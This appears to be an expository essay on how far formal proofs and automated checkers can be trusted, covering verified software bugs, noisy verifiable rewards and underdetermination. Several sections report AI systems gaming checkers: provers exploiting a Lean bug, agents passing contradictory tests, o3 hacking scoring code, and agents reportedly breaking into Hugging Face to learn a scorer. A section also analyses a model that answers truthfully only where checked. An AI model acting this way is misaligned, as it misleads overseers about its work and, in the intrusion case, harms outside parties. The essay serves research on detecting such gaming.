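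CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it and several ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with different compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. This avoids the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the correct output in advance, because if a valid program gives different outputs, at least one compiler is wrong. The method requires each program to have a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation that have no defined meaning and 52 that leave a choice to the compiler, so Csmith had to keep all of these from affecting the output.

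In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program, but CompCert did so only because of bugs in parts that its developers had not proved correct. Csmith found no bugs in the CompCert stages that rearrange code to make it faster, though it found some in those stages of every other compiler. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their later finding that, by early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

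That is impressive, although Csmith did not generate programs with strings or fractional numbers. Yang and colleagues add that a verified compiler is only as good as its specifications of what C programs and machine instructions mean, which are long and easy to get wrong.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate by sending messages over a network that may lose, delay or repeat them. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects a protocol to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that check the proofs.

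In one case the proof relied on the network never delivering a message twice. Real networks sometimes do, and when that happened the system broke its proved guarantee. Most of the other bugs also arose where proved code met unproved code, so Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing those places, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

The most recent case is lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, together with proofs. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* removed the theorems and documentation from the code, so that Claude would not know it had been verified, and then had Claude attack it. Claude ran sixteen fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes, which completed 105,823,818 executions in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled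 on known attacks against zlib, the standard compression library.

None of this produced a memory error in the verified code, but the fuzzers did find a serious one in Lean's runtime, which the code relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. This sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file can cause this.

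The other fault was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. It accepted whatever size a file's header listed, without checking it against the file's actual length. A tiny file whose header listed a size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash.

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker can send any file. The theorem alone also doesn't rule out a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged.

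Across the three studies, the proofs held up well, and the faults lay in assumptions about things outside the verified code: that the network never repeats a message, that the runtime reserves enough memory, that a file's header is accurate. The evidence for the proved parts is weaker than the totals suggest, because each method detects only particular kinds of fault. A fuzzer that checks for memory errors, for example, won't detect that a program returns the wrong data. And if a server crashes because one of the assumptions fails, it makes little difference to its owner that the proved part was working correctly.

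### Stating the edge in the theorem

Authors can make these assumptions easier to find by writing them into the theorem. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean proof about software that the company StarkWare uses to certify that a program has run to completion. The certificate depends on a system of equations, and Avigad, Ganor and colleagues proved that this system has a solution only if the program finished.

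They could not simply copy the equations into Lean, because the list was too long and had too little structure to reason about. Instead, they translated parts of the code that generates the equations, choosing which parts to model and which to trust. They did not model the code that gathers messages from the system's many components. The theorem's hypotheses state what that code is supposed to deliver, so a reader can see that the conclusion depends on it.

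The certificate also relies on a random number, and a small set of values would make the check accept a false claim. The theorem assumes that the number is not one of these values, and Avigad and colleagues prove that they are rare enough for the risk to be negligible.

This doesn't make the assumptions true, so someone still has to confirm that StarkWare's code does what the hypotheses require and that the Lean translation matches the original. Listing assumptions also works only for those someone has noticed. People who never considered that a network might repeat a message would not have listed the assumption that it doesn't.

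### What real-world trials add

A trial of the real system tests all the assumptions together, including any that nobody thought of. The fuzzers found the overflow in Lean's runtime because they ran the compiled program, which includes the runtime. Someone studying only the theorems about lean-zip would not have found it.

But trials are slow, so researchers seldom run many. On Hickok's physical arm, an agent built on a language model succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts (64%), and the learned policy it delegated grasping to succeeded in 24 of 45 (53%) by itself. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are about 50% to 77% for the agent and about 39% to 67% for the policy. Hickok's simulated evaluation has 916 episodes for each policy, so its estimates are much more precise, but success in simulation is less relevant.

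Trials also depend on assumptions, such as that the equipment is typical. Hickok notes that the motors of two nominally identical arms can be offset differently, and that a laboratory testing many arms reported a misaligned camera and objects that wore out during the evaluation. Trials must also resemble later use. A hundred successful landings in calm weather are poor evidence about landings in storms. A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that two policies with the same rate may differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures could be critical once the robot is in use.

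Somebody also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. A simulator records every object's exact position, so Hickok could define "next to" as within two inches and have a program apply the rule. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) notes that experiments with physical robots typically rely on human operators to record successes and failures, which is tedious and introduces bias. The trial meant to validate the simulator may therefore depend on a fallible supervisor's labels. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the criterion beforehand, recording each attempt on video and having several people judge it separately, provided those people don't all make the same mistake.

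## What happens when a model searches for or trains on a checker's approval

Using a checker's verdicts to choose among a model's answers, or to train the model, favours whatever the checker accepts. If a false assumption lets some wrong answers through, both procedures favour those answers too. Duhem's physicists also had to work out which of their assumptions was false, but nothing in nature was selected to exploit the false one. The light in Foucault's experiment would have travelled at the same speed whatever flaws his apparatus had.

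### Drawing answers until one passes

Suppose each answer that a model proposes is right with probability p = 0.05. The checker accepts every right answer, but it also accepts a fraction a = 0.02 of the wrong ones. A program draws answers one at a time and returns the first that passes. An accepted answer is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)a) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019) ≈ 72%.

The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula. More draws make the program more likely to return something, but what it returns is still wrong 28% of the time. Lowering that to 1% would require reducing the false-acceptance rate from 2% to about 0.05%.

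If the model can't solve the problem, every answer the checker accepts is wrong. If the checker has a 2% chance of accepting each wrong answer, it will accept at least one of 100 draws with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which problems are hopeless. The table shows the results when half the problems are of the first kind and half are hopeless.

| Draws allowed per problem | Solvable problems with an accepted answer | Hopeless problems with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are right, over all problems |
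|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 56% |
| 10 | 51% | 18% | 53% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 87% | 39% |

In every row, 72% of the accepted answers on solvable problems are right. The overall percentage falls because the extra draws mostly add accepted answers on unsolvable problems, where no answer could be right.

### What repeated sampling did to code

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on models that are now old. They sampled at least 200 programs from each model for every HumanEval task and kept those that passed the original tests. They then ran these programs on the much larger EvalPlus test set, which they had not used for selection.

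The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some of the weaker models, programs that passed were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so drawing more samples would not have let them match it. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. In one such task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted every number to an integer first, and passed because the original tests contained only integers.

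The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of draws, for the reason given in the table. The models solved the easy tasks within a few draws, and a false acceptance was most likely on the tasks that remained. Stroebl and colleagues found the rise surprising at first, since each draw is independent of the last.

They then penalized wrong programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. If the penalty is high enough, the best number is zero. In the first example above, an accepted answer is worth using only if the penalty for a wrong one is less than about 2.6 times the reward for a right one.

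Stroebl and colleagues treated proof checkers as free of this problem because they assumed that an accepted proof is guaranteed to be correct. That assumption was common in 2024, but the accepted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture has since shown that it needs qualification.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) later warned that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the two are compatible because the earlier one concerns the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and the later one concerns the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Suppose a strong model is right 60% of the time, and 10% of its wrong answers pass. Its accepted answers are right 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the weak model in the first example, although its wrong answers are five times as likely to pass. On a problem neither model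 can solve, the checker accepts at least one of ten answers 65% of the time for the strong model and 18% of the time for the weak one.

A checker's false-acceptance rate depends on the model whose work it checks, so a rate measured on last year's model may be wrong for this year's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring the rate again whenever the model changes, which happens continually during training.

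### Training on a checker that makes random mistakes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker's verdict replaces a human rating. The model answers a problem many times and receives a reward of 1 for each answer the checker accepts and 0 for each one it rejects. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, worked out what happens if the checker errs at fixed rates. It accepts each wrong answer with probability a and rejects each right answer with probability b, whatever else is true of the answer. The average reward is then a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one, and the difference between them is

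(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right answers at rate b, right answers receive a higher average reward as long as a + b is below 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, right answers average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. Even when the checker is wrong 40% of the time in both directions, right answers average 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4. At a + b = 1, the verdict carries no information.

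The first of their two corrections replaces each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

In the example, an acceptance now counts as 0.9/0.7, about 1.29, and a rejection as −0.1/0.7, about −0.14. A right answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as with a perfect checker. However, the division magnifies random variation when a + b is close to 1.

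Their second correction needs only b. It gives an acceptance the weight b and a rejection the weight b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The checker accepts 80% of right answers, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so theirs is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore pushes wrong answers down and, on average, does not push right ones in either direction.

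Under these assumptions, training on uncorrected rewards should also move the model in the right direction. The average reward is the true reward multiplied by 1 − a − b, plus a constant, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update. The noise makes the steps smaller and more erratic. The case for correcting the noise therefore rests mostly on experiments.

In their main experiment with a real checker, Cai and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics problems. A rule-based program compared final answers, and it usually erred by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. To estimate b during training, they sent a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion, which they called an appeal. Suppose the program accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the language model overturns 7 of 70 sampled rejections.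 That suggests about 70 wrongful rejections in all, so b is roughly 70/370, or 19%.

The table gives the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, over six sets of test problems.

| Model | Before training | Rules | Language-model judge | Rules and appeals | Rules, appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
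| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction helped every model, but only by about two points over the plain rules. The judge was the worst of the four reward schemes for every model, and it left the Llama model worse than before training. Random mistakes with a + b below 1 should not make a model worse. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a certain stock phrase. A model in training could learn to write such a phrase much more easily than it could learn mathematics.

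They also tested artificial errors that depended on an answer's format. The checker rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This is reassuring about false rejections. But the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, so the model could not have learned to favor a kind of wrong answer that passed more often than others.

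### When one kind of wrong answer nearly always passes

Suppose a model is right on 40% of its honest attempts, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of ordinary wrong ones. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.372. A trick answer that is wrong but accepted 95% of the time gets an average of 0.95, which is higher than even the 0.9 for a right answer.

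At first, only one answer in a thousand uses the trick. Someone who measured the false-acceptance rate would get 2.2%, find that a + b was far below 1, and conclude that training was safe.

In a simple form of training, the trainer keeps the accepted answers and retrains the model to produce tricks and honest attempts in the same proportions as in that accepted set. Each round then multiplies the ratio of tricks to honest attempts by 0.95/0.372, or about 2.55. The table assumes that the model gets no better at honest work during training.

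| Rounds of training | Answers that use the trick | Answers the checker accepts | Answers that are right | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 40% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 43% | 36% | 16% |
| 10 | 92% | 90% | 3% | 91% |

The checker hasn't changed, but its false-acceptance rate rises because most of the model's wrong answers are now of the one kind the checker can't catch. A trainer who watched only the acceptance rate would think the model had improved enormously.

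The first correction doesn't help. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, it raises the trick's average reward from 0.95 to 1.06 and the honest attempt's from 0.372 to 0.40. The same formula applies to both, so the trick still has the higher average reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on an answer's content. In that case, they treat a and b as average rates and don't claim to remove all the bias.

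On hard problems, a trick that fools the checker is most likely to earn more reward than honest attempts. If honest attempts are right only 1% of the time, their average reward is about 0.03, so a trick that passes 5% of the time earns more.

A model has to produce a trick that fools the checker before training can reinforce it. If the trick would turn up once in a billion answers and training involves a million, it will probably never appear. A model that has seen descriptions of such tricks, or can reason about how the checker works, may find one much sooner.

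### Proofs that passed through a bug in Lean

In April 2025 the company DeepSeek released two models that write Lean proofs, one about a hundred times the size of the other. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes their training. In each round of the final stage, the models made 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not.

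The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a difficult American undergraduate competition. The smaller model solved 13 that the larger one had not, which surprised Ren and colleagues. They noticed that it often used a technique for reasoning about the sizes of finite sets that did not appear in the larger model's proofs, and discussed this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

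Some of these proofs were unfinished. A bug in Lean's interface, outside the kernel, could let a proof with a gap in it compile without the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek's models relied on this bug, including two for PutnamBench problems. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang reported a larger audit in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They ran three provers on four benchmarks, using an older version of Lean in which such proofs still compiled. They had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that compiled, and discarded any proof that relied on the axiom Lean inserts where a proof is missing. Only the smaller DeepSeek model lost any proofs, and only on PutnamBench.

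| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts, 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Making four times as many independent attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but four of the five additional proofs were false. The tree search uses the compiler's results on earlier attempts to decide which plans to pursue next. It found more real proofs than independent attempts did, and also more false ones. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search for the false proofs, which is reasonable because the figures come from single runs and the model also produced false proofs without it. They suggest that the model already tends to produce such proofs and that searching could increase the number that pass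 the compiler.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the lesson Ammanamanchi and colleagues draw, that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit *any* loophole that increases reward. Developers also trained the other two provers on a proof assistant's verdicts, and the audit removed none of their proofs. On a set of 200 physics problems, the DeepSeek model produced the suspicious pattern for only one, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang think the model lacked the physics knowledge to write the surrounding Lean code. The counts also don't show whether reinforcement learning created the behavior or strengthened an existing one.

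### Coding agents that pass without doing the task

Gaming is harder to separate from ordinary error in code. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, but many of the rejected patches could be genuine attempts with a bug that the original tests missed.

To distinguish programs that do the task from programs that only pass the tests, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that they contradicted the written description of the task. A program that follows the description must then fail, so every program that passes has violated it. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

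METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined what agents did and reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at one set of research-engineering tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could see the scoring code in the first set. Both rates describe models from 2025 and don't carry over to current ones, but they show how strongly the rate can depend on the set-up.

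In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### What the remedies assume

The obvious response to a loophole is to make the checker stricter. Listing the axioms a proof uses works well because it tests for something every proof with a gap has in common, however the gap got past the compiler. Vamshi and Yang also searched for textual signs that earlier work had linked to the bug, but only as a first screen. A legitimate proof can contain the same text, and a new exploit may contain none of it. The axiom check still depends on the kernel being sound and the theorem being the intended one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend building the strictest available checks into the reward, which removes the incentive for the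 exploits those checks catch.

A stricter rule usually rejects more right answers, and this matters more in training than in search. Suppose a stricter rule lowers a from 0.1 to 0.01 but raises b from 0.2 to 0.5. For the model that is right 5% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 30% to 72%, which clearly helps anyone who will use them. In training, the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers shrinks from 0.7 to 0.49, so the model may learn more slowly. That is probably acceptable if the stricter rule also blocks a trick for getting wrong answers accepted.

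Hidden tests catch programs like the lookup table. They also let researchers measure the problem. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gaps they found if they had used the same tests to select programs and to score them. But hidden tests only help when the weakness is in the choice of inputs. New inputs won't expose a program that passes because of a fault in the software that runs the tests. Hidden tests also lose their value when their results decide the reward or when someone keeps resubmitting.

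People can also audit a random sample of accepted answers. In the earlier example, the trick accounts for about one accepted answer in 400 before training begins, so an auditor would have to examine nearly 1,200 for a 95% chance of seeing it. After five rounds of training, it accounts for more than a fifth of accepted answers, and examining 13 gives the same chance. Auditing at intervals during training is therefore much more effective than one careful audit at the start. In this case, an audit after five rounds is early enough to save the model, since 36% of its answers are still right. This assumes that the auditor can recognize a wrong answer. The supervisor who drops the third carry would approve answers produced by a trick that drops it too.

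Cai and colleagues used appeals to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected, and their estimate of b treats every accepted answer as right. That is reasonable for a rule that compares final answers and rarely accepts a wrong one, but the procedure can't discover a wrong answer that tricks the rules, because accepted answers are never rechecked.

Pooling several language-model auditors can improve accuracy. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* reports that the Weaver system, which weights pooled judges by their estimated accuracy, raised a Llama model to an average of 86.2% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. But according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extra judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if they share a blind spot. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of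 three accepts it 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75% of the time, so training would favour that answer.

An auditor who finds a trick can add a penalty for it to the reward. This removes the incentive to use that trick, but it also makes her audit part of the checker, so training will favour any variant she fails to notice. Keeping the audit out of the reward preserves it as an independent measure of how often the checker is wrong, but the model is still rewarded for the trick. She can get some of both benefits by repairing the checker, restarting from a version of the model that predates the trick, and keeping a second audit that never affects the reward. This works only if the second audit can catch tricks that the first one misses.

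## Which ties a checker can settle, and which it cannot reach

Even a sound checker with the right specification, which no model has found a way to game, gives verdicts on only some questions. The calculator broke the tie between T (the right answer is the true sum) and S (the right answer is whatever the supervisor writes) only for the sums somebody typed into it. A trainer usually also cares about questions that no checker can decide.

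### When a new instrument breaks an old tie

The philosopher Lawrence Sklar called ties that new evidence could break "transient". For example, Auguste Comte wrote in the 1830s that people could never learn what the stars are made of, but within thirty years scientists were working it out from the spectrum of starlight.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that apparently permanent ties may end in the same way. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, sets out their three premises:

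- What people can observe depends on their current knowledge and technology.
- A theory usually needs auxiliary assumptions before it predicts any observation.
- The available auxiliary assumptions change, as people abandon some and add others.

Two theories are empirically equivalent if they have the same observable consequences. If the premises are true, theories are equivalent only as of a given date, because a new instrument or auxiliary assumption may give them different consequences.

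A checker such as a calculator can settle the tie between hypotheses T and S, which the supervisor's labels alone leave open. Once the trainer assumes that the calculator shows right answers, the two hypotheses predict different readings.

Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a claim that doesn't predict it. In Singh's example, continental drift implies both that regional climates have changed and that old rocks are magnetized in a different direction from today's pole. The magnetic evidence supports continental drift, and through it the claim about climates, even though that claim alone doesn't imply anything about magnetism. In the same way, verdicts on short sums can support a claim about long ones by supporting a general procedure that covers both.

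Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, accept most of this reasoning but think it shows only that science has tools that may eventually break a tie. The same seems true of checkers, since the calculator was easy to find but nobody has an instrument that measures which of two condolence letters is kinder.

### Kukla's reply

André Kukla answered in 1996 with ways to construct an empirically equivalent rival to any theory. In one such rival, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the world follows the original theory whenever someone is observing and an incompatible theory the rest of the time. A new instrument can't refute this rival, because using the instrument is observing.

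Kyle Stanford objects in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* that such recipes merely replace underdetermination with familiar philosophical puzzles. Like Descartes's demon, Kukla's rival casts equal doubt on every claim to knowledge, so it poses no special problem for science. Stanford takes transient ties more seriously if they keep recurring. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported as well as the ones they held, and probably still do.

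Stanford's objection is persuasive for stars and rocks, because nobody knows of anything that would make them behave differently when unobserved. It is less persuasive for a learner, because its trainer may reward it differently on questions she can check than on questions she can't.

### True answers only where a checker runs

Suppose the calculator accepts numbers of up to four digits. The trainer uses it to reward answers to short sums, and for longer ones she relies on the supervisor, who still drops the third carry. Under a mixed hypothesis, M, the right answer is the true one wherever a checker runs and the supervisor's opinion everywhere else.

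| Sum | Answer that earns the reward | T | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 + 3275 | 5142 (calculator) | 5142 | 4142 | 5142 |
| 3689 + 2745 | 6434 (calculator) | 6434 | 5434 | 6434 |
| 21486 + 32357 | 53843 (supervisor) | 53843 | 53843 | 53843 |
| 21867 + 33275 | 54142 (supervisor) | 55142 | 54142 | 54142 |

M matches all four rewarded answers, T matches three and S matches two. As before, T can account for the last label if that label was a slip. T and M are then tied, but they give different answers when the next long sum has three carries.

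More data of the same kind won't help. Let C be the set of questions the checker can decide, and suppose a model M gives the true answer to every question in C and the supervisor's answer to every other question. If the checker is sound, its verdicts can't contradict M, because they only concern questions in C. The training labels can't contradict M either, because they are the supervisor's answers to questions outside C.

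M resembles an example that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. A thing is "grue" if it is green and people first examine it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need the date depends on the vocabulary we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if first examined before the date, green otherwise) would have to mention the date to define "green".

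M is less far-fetched than grue because the source of the reward changes at the edge of C, whereas nobody expects anything to happen to emeralds on the chosen date. A learner that follows M also earns more reward than one that follows T.

To follow M, a learner has to recognize the edge, which is easy when the edge is the number of digits. Ansh warns that models will probably be able to distinguish subjects where people can evaluate answers from the subjects people ultimately care about. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about OpenAI's weak-to-strong research, uses the phrase "leap of faith on generalization" for relying on a model's answers to questions nobody can check. It adds that we should expect superhuman models to know when people are taking that leap.

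One version of M puts the edge around every question that any checker will ever decide, so no checker's verdict could ever break a tie between it and T. But a learner can't tell which questions will have a checker in 2040, so it could at best follow a rough guess at that edge, and future checkers could test that guess.

### What would count against the mixed hypothesis

T is a single rule for adding, while M combines a correct rule, the supervisor's rule and a boundary between the cases where each applies. If the trainer uses only the calculator, T and M earn the same reward, and a preference for simple rules may favour T. If she also rewards agreement with the supervisor on long sums, T loses reward whenever the supervisor is wrong, and is favoured only if the preference for simplicity outweighs that loss.

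A researcher could also look inside the learner. If it adds long and short sums by the same steps, with nothing that drops a carry on the long ones, that is good evidence against M. Finding the right answer in its activations would be weaker evidence, because a learner might compute 55142 and still write 54142. The "quirky" models that were wrong whenever the prompt mentioned Bob often still carried information about the right answer.

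The learner's other answers can also be evidence. The sum 21867 + 33275 is 20000 + 30000 plus 1867 + 3275. The calculator gives 5142 for the second part, so the whole must be 55142, and a learner that answers 54142 contradicts its own answers to the parts. The OpenAI post recommends many consistency checks, including splitting up tasks and asking the same question in different ways. According to the post, a model that passes them all is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". But splitting up a question lets a checker settle it only if the checker can decide the parts, and the kindness of a letter doesn't divide into such parts.

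The most direct test is to extend the checker. A calculator that accepts five digits would refute the version of M whose edge is at four, but not a version whose edge is at five. Ansh proposes a related test, in which researchers withhold the known answers in a subject during training and then use them to score the model. This can show how training generalizes across an artificial edge, but not across the edge between questions that have known answers and questions that don't.

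A trainer could try to remove the advantage of matching the supervisor's errors by having an expert replace the supervisor on a random 1% of long sums. Say that matching the supervisor's label earns a reward of 1 and matching the expert's answer earns w. When the supervisor is wrong, the true answer earns 0.01w on average and the supervisor's answer earns 0.99, so the true answer earns more only if w is above 99. Such large, rare rewards would make training erratic, but the method works in principle if the learner can't predict which sums the expert will check. It also requires an expert who can find the answer, even if doing so is expensive.

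### Training with a checker and testing without one

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how far the benefits of training with a checker extend. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts (5,000), and varied only the choice of prompts and the source of the reward. For mathematics, a rule-based program compared the final answer with a reference answer. For questions from many subjects, a small language model made the comparison. Other runs used a reward model without a reference answer.

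The table gives scores in per cent. HumanEval tests code, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the model's replies over another model's on open-ended requests.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
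| Many subjects, answer comparison | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics with checker, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Training on mathematics with a checker greatly improved the model's code, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It did not improve the GPQA score, and training on many subjects lowered that score by 4.5 points. The drop amounts to nine of the 198 questions, so it could be chance, but neither result suggests transfer to science.

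The checker-trained models also improved on open-ended requests, but much less than the model trained on chat with a reward model. The mathematics run gained 45% as much as that model on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. More checkable data may not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with the same answer comparison on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two benchmarks.

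We can't tell from these gains whether the models' open-ended answers became more correct, because the judge was another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and the scores measure its approval. The problem is clearest in the last row of the table. That model's rewards followed the pattern of M, with a checker's verdicts on mathematics and a learned judge's opinion on everything else, and Yin and colleagues then evaluated it in much the same way. A model that had adopted M would do at least as well on such tests as one that had adopted T.

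None of their benchmarks measures honesty, such as whether a model admits that it doesn't know, and the rewards didn't encourage such admissions. The rule-based checker gave 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scored 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scored 0. In the run on many subjects, a response with no final answer scored −0.5, lower than the 0 for a wrong answer. If the effect of these rewards carried over to questions without a checker, the model would be more willing to guess on them.

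Another approach extends the reward to questions that no existing program can grade. *RLPR* (2025) bases the reward on the probability that the model assigns to each token of a reference answer. This removes the need for a program to compare answers, but somebody still has to supply the reference answer, and if that person is the supervisor, any mistakes in her answer carry over into the reward.

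The table also gives reason to doubt that the gains in mathematics came from the checker. The model trained on chat, without a checker, scored 79.2% on MATH500, while the model trained on mathematics with one scored 79.8%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may itself have learned something about correctness. It may also be that the model being trained could already do much of the mathematics, and that several kinds of training bring this ability out.

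### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. The random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse. The Qwen model's gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

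*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that rewarding wrong answers also noticeably raised the Qwen model's score, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. A version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions gained only slightly.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, one of which is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On problems it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small gain on another test, LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. That suggests the model had learned to present its answers in the expected format.

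Another explanation is a side effect of clipping, a common rule that limits how far each update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the limit only restrains decreases. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so tokens that are already likely tend to become likelier. For this Qwen model, that would strengthen its tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

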